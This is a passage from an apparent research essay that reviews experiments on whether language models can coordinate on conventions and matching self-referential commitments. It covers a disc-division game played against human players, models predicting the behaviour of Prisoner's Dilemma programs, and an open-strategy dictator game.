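Hayler and colleagues tried a more general set of written principles, called a coordination-friendly definition. Under this definition, a model should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that could be swapped for another equally good convention. This is similar to other-play, but it is an instruction instead of a training method. With these principles, all 16 pairings of four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of successful coordination from other games did not achieve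 this.

The principles solve the problem by avoiding conventions, so they lower scores where a convention would have worked. In the card game where nearly every program matched A with 1, the principles reduced the average score between different models from 9.5 to 7.1, which is below the score for the safe option. In a ten-round game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged about 96 points by building a convention as they played. With the principles, they took the safe option every time and scored 50. An automated search found a shorter instruction, to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, which improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results further.

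If applied to commitments, the principles would probably count against copy-checkers, because each wording of a copy-checker is a convention that could be swapped for an equally good one. Programs that search for proofs or simulate each other depend much less on such conventions. The studies didn't test whether models given these principles would choose such programs.

### Dividing discs with people

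Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players have bases on a nine-by-nine board with several discs of different values. Each player separately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. For example, if both claim a disc worth 3, each loses 0.6.

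The researchers matched GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of university students from an earlier experiment. These were the combined scores over all the boards:

| Players | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Two people | 51 |
| A person and a GPT-oss model | 61 |
| A person and a fixed rule that gives each disc to the nearest player | 66 or 76, depending on which side the rule plays |
| Two players who claim every disc | −42 |

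The models behaved much like the fixed rule, even without instructions to cooperate. They used closeness as a cue for who should get a disc, as many people do in similar games. GPT-oss-120B and the smaller GPT-oss-20B each earned roughly 28.5 points, but their human partners averaged 32 with the larger model and 19 with the smaller one. More reasoning again made no consistent difference.

This is encouraging for parties who have to choose between unequal outcomes, but the board helps them a lot. Closeness connects each disc with a particular player, and a disagreement loses them only a fifth of one disc's value. Two copy-checkers with different targets have no such cue, and a single disagreement ruins the whole deal.

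### Reading and writing programs

Language models could also help commitments match by reading them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models understand strategic code, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still 84.2% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models therefore don't depend heavily on helpful names, which is promising for recognising the same commitment in different wordings. The models were less accurate with programs that make random choices, as ε-grounded programs do.

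At 84% accuracy, two willing programs that each relied on a model to read the other would both read correctly only about 71% of the time, if their errors were independent. A model's mistake could also do more harm than a copy-checker's, because a model that took a defector for a cooperator would leave its side with nothing. However, these figures come from models released by 2025. Newer models are much better at programming, but there seems to be no published rerun of the test with them.

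The test also leaves out the hardest part of reading a conditional commitment, which arises when two such commitments interact and each one's action depends on how it reads the other. An opponent that always cooperates does so whatever the program's text is.

In the study's ten-round program games, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. But about 90% of the programs in later rounds reacted to the opponent's previous program. The model was reading that program between rounds and adapting, rather than writing programs that would read the opponent's code during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its programs also became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which bases its moves on the history of play.

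### Commitments written in ordinary prose

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* comes closer to testing commitments that refer to each other. One player reads the other's written strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. The players then swap roles. A single model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and decides what the first player's strategy requires. One of the nine strategies, called Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with Mirror.

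When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule is satisfied whether both share or both take. DupocBot resolves a similar circularity through Löb's theorem, but Claude Opus 4.6 only had to interpret the text, and it decided that the copies should share. It also had Mirror share with every other strategy except the one that always takes, and those strategies all shared with Mirror.

Differences in wording prevented cooperation far less often than they would among copy-checkers. The seven conditional strategies form 21 pairs of different strategies, and both players shared in 15 of them. Seven copy-checkers with different texts would never have cooperated with each other. However, they would have avoided the losses that occurred in five of the other six pairs, where one player shared and the other took everything, mostly because the strategies differed in how they treat people who are generous to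 everyone.

The tournament still leaves out much of the matching problem. Its nine strategies were chosen to differ, whereas matching requires separate authors to try to write the same thing. One model interprets all nine, so both sides resolve the circularity in Mirror's rule the same way. If each side used its own model, one might interpret the rule as making two Mirrors share and the other as making them take, just as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the light opposite meanings.

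None of these studies tests whether separate models would write matching self-referential contracts without contact. The agreement rates for one-word answers are a poor guide to how often the contracts would match. Ballestero and colleagues corrected spelling and merged singular and plural forms before comparing answers, so "rose" and "roses" counted as a match, but a copy-checker would treat them as different. A contract could also depend on many choices. If there were ten independent choices, and copies of a model matched on each one 72% of the time, as they did for one-word answers, the whole text would match about 4% of the time. At the 52% rate for different models, it would match about once in 700 attempts. The real figures could be much higher, since two models might reproduce the same well-known example program.
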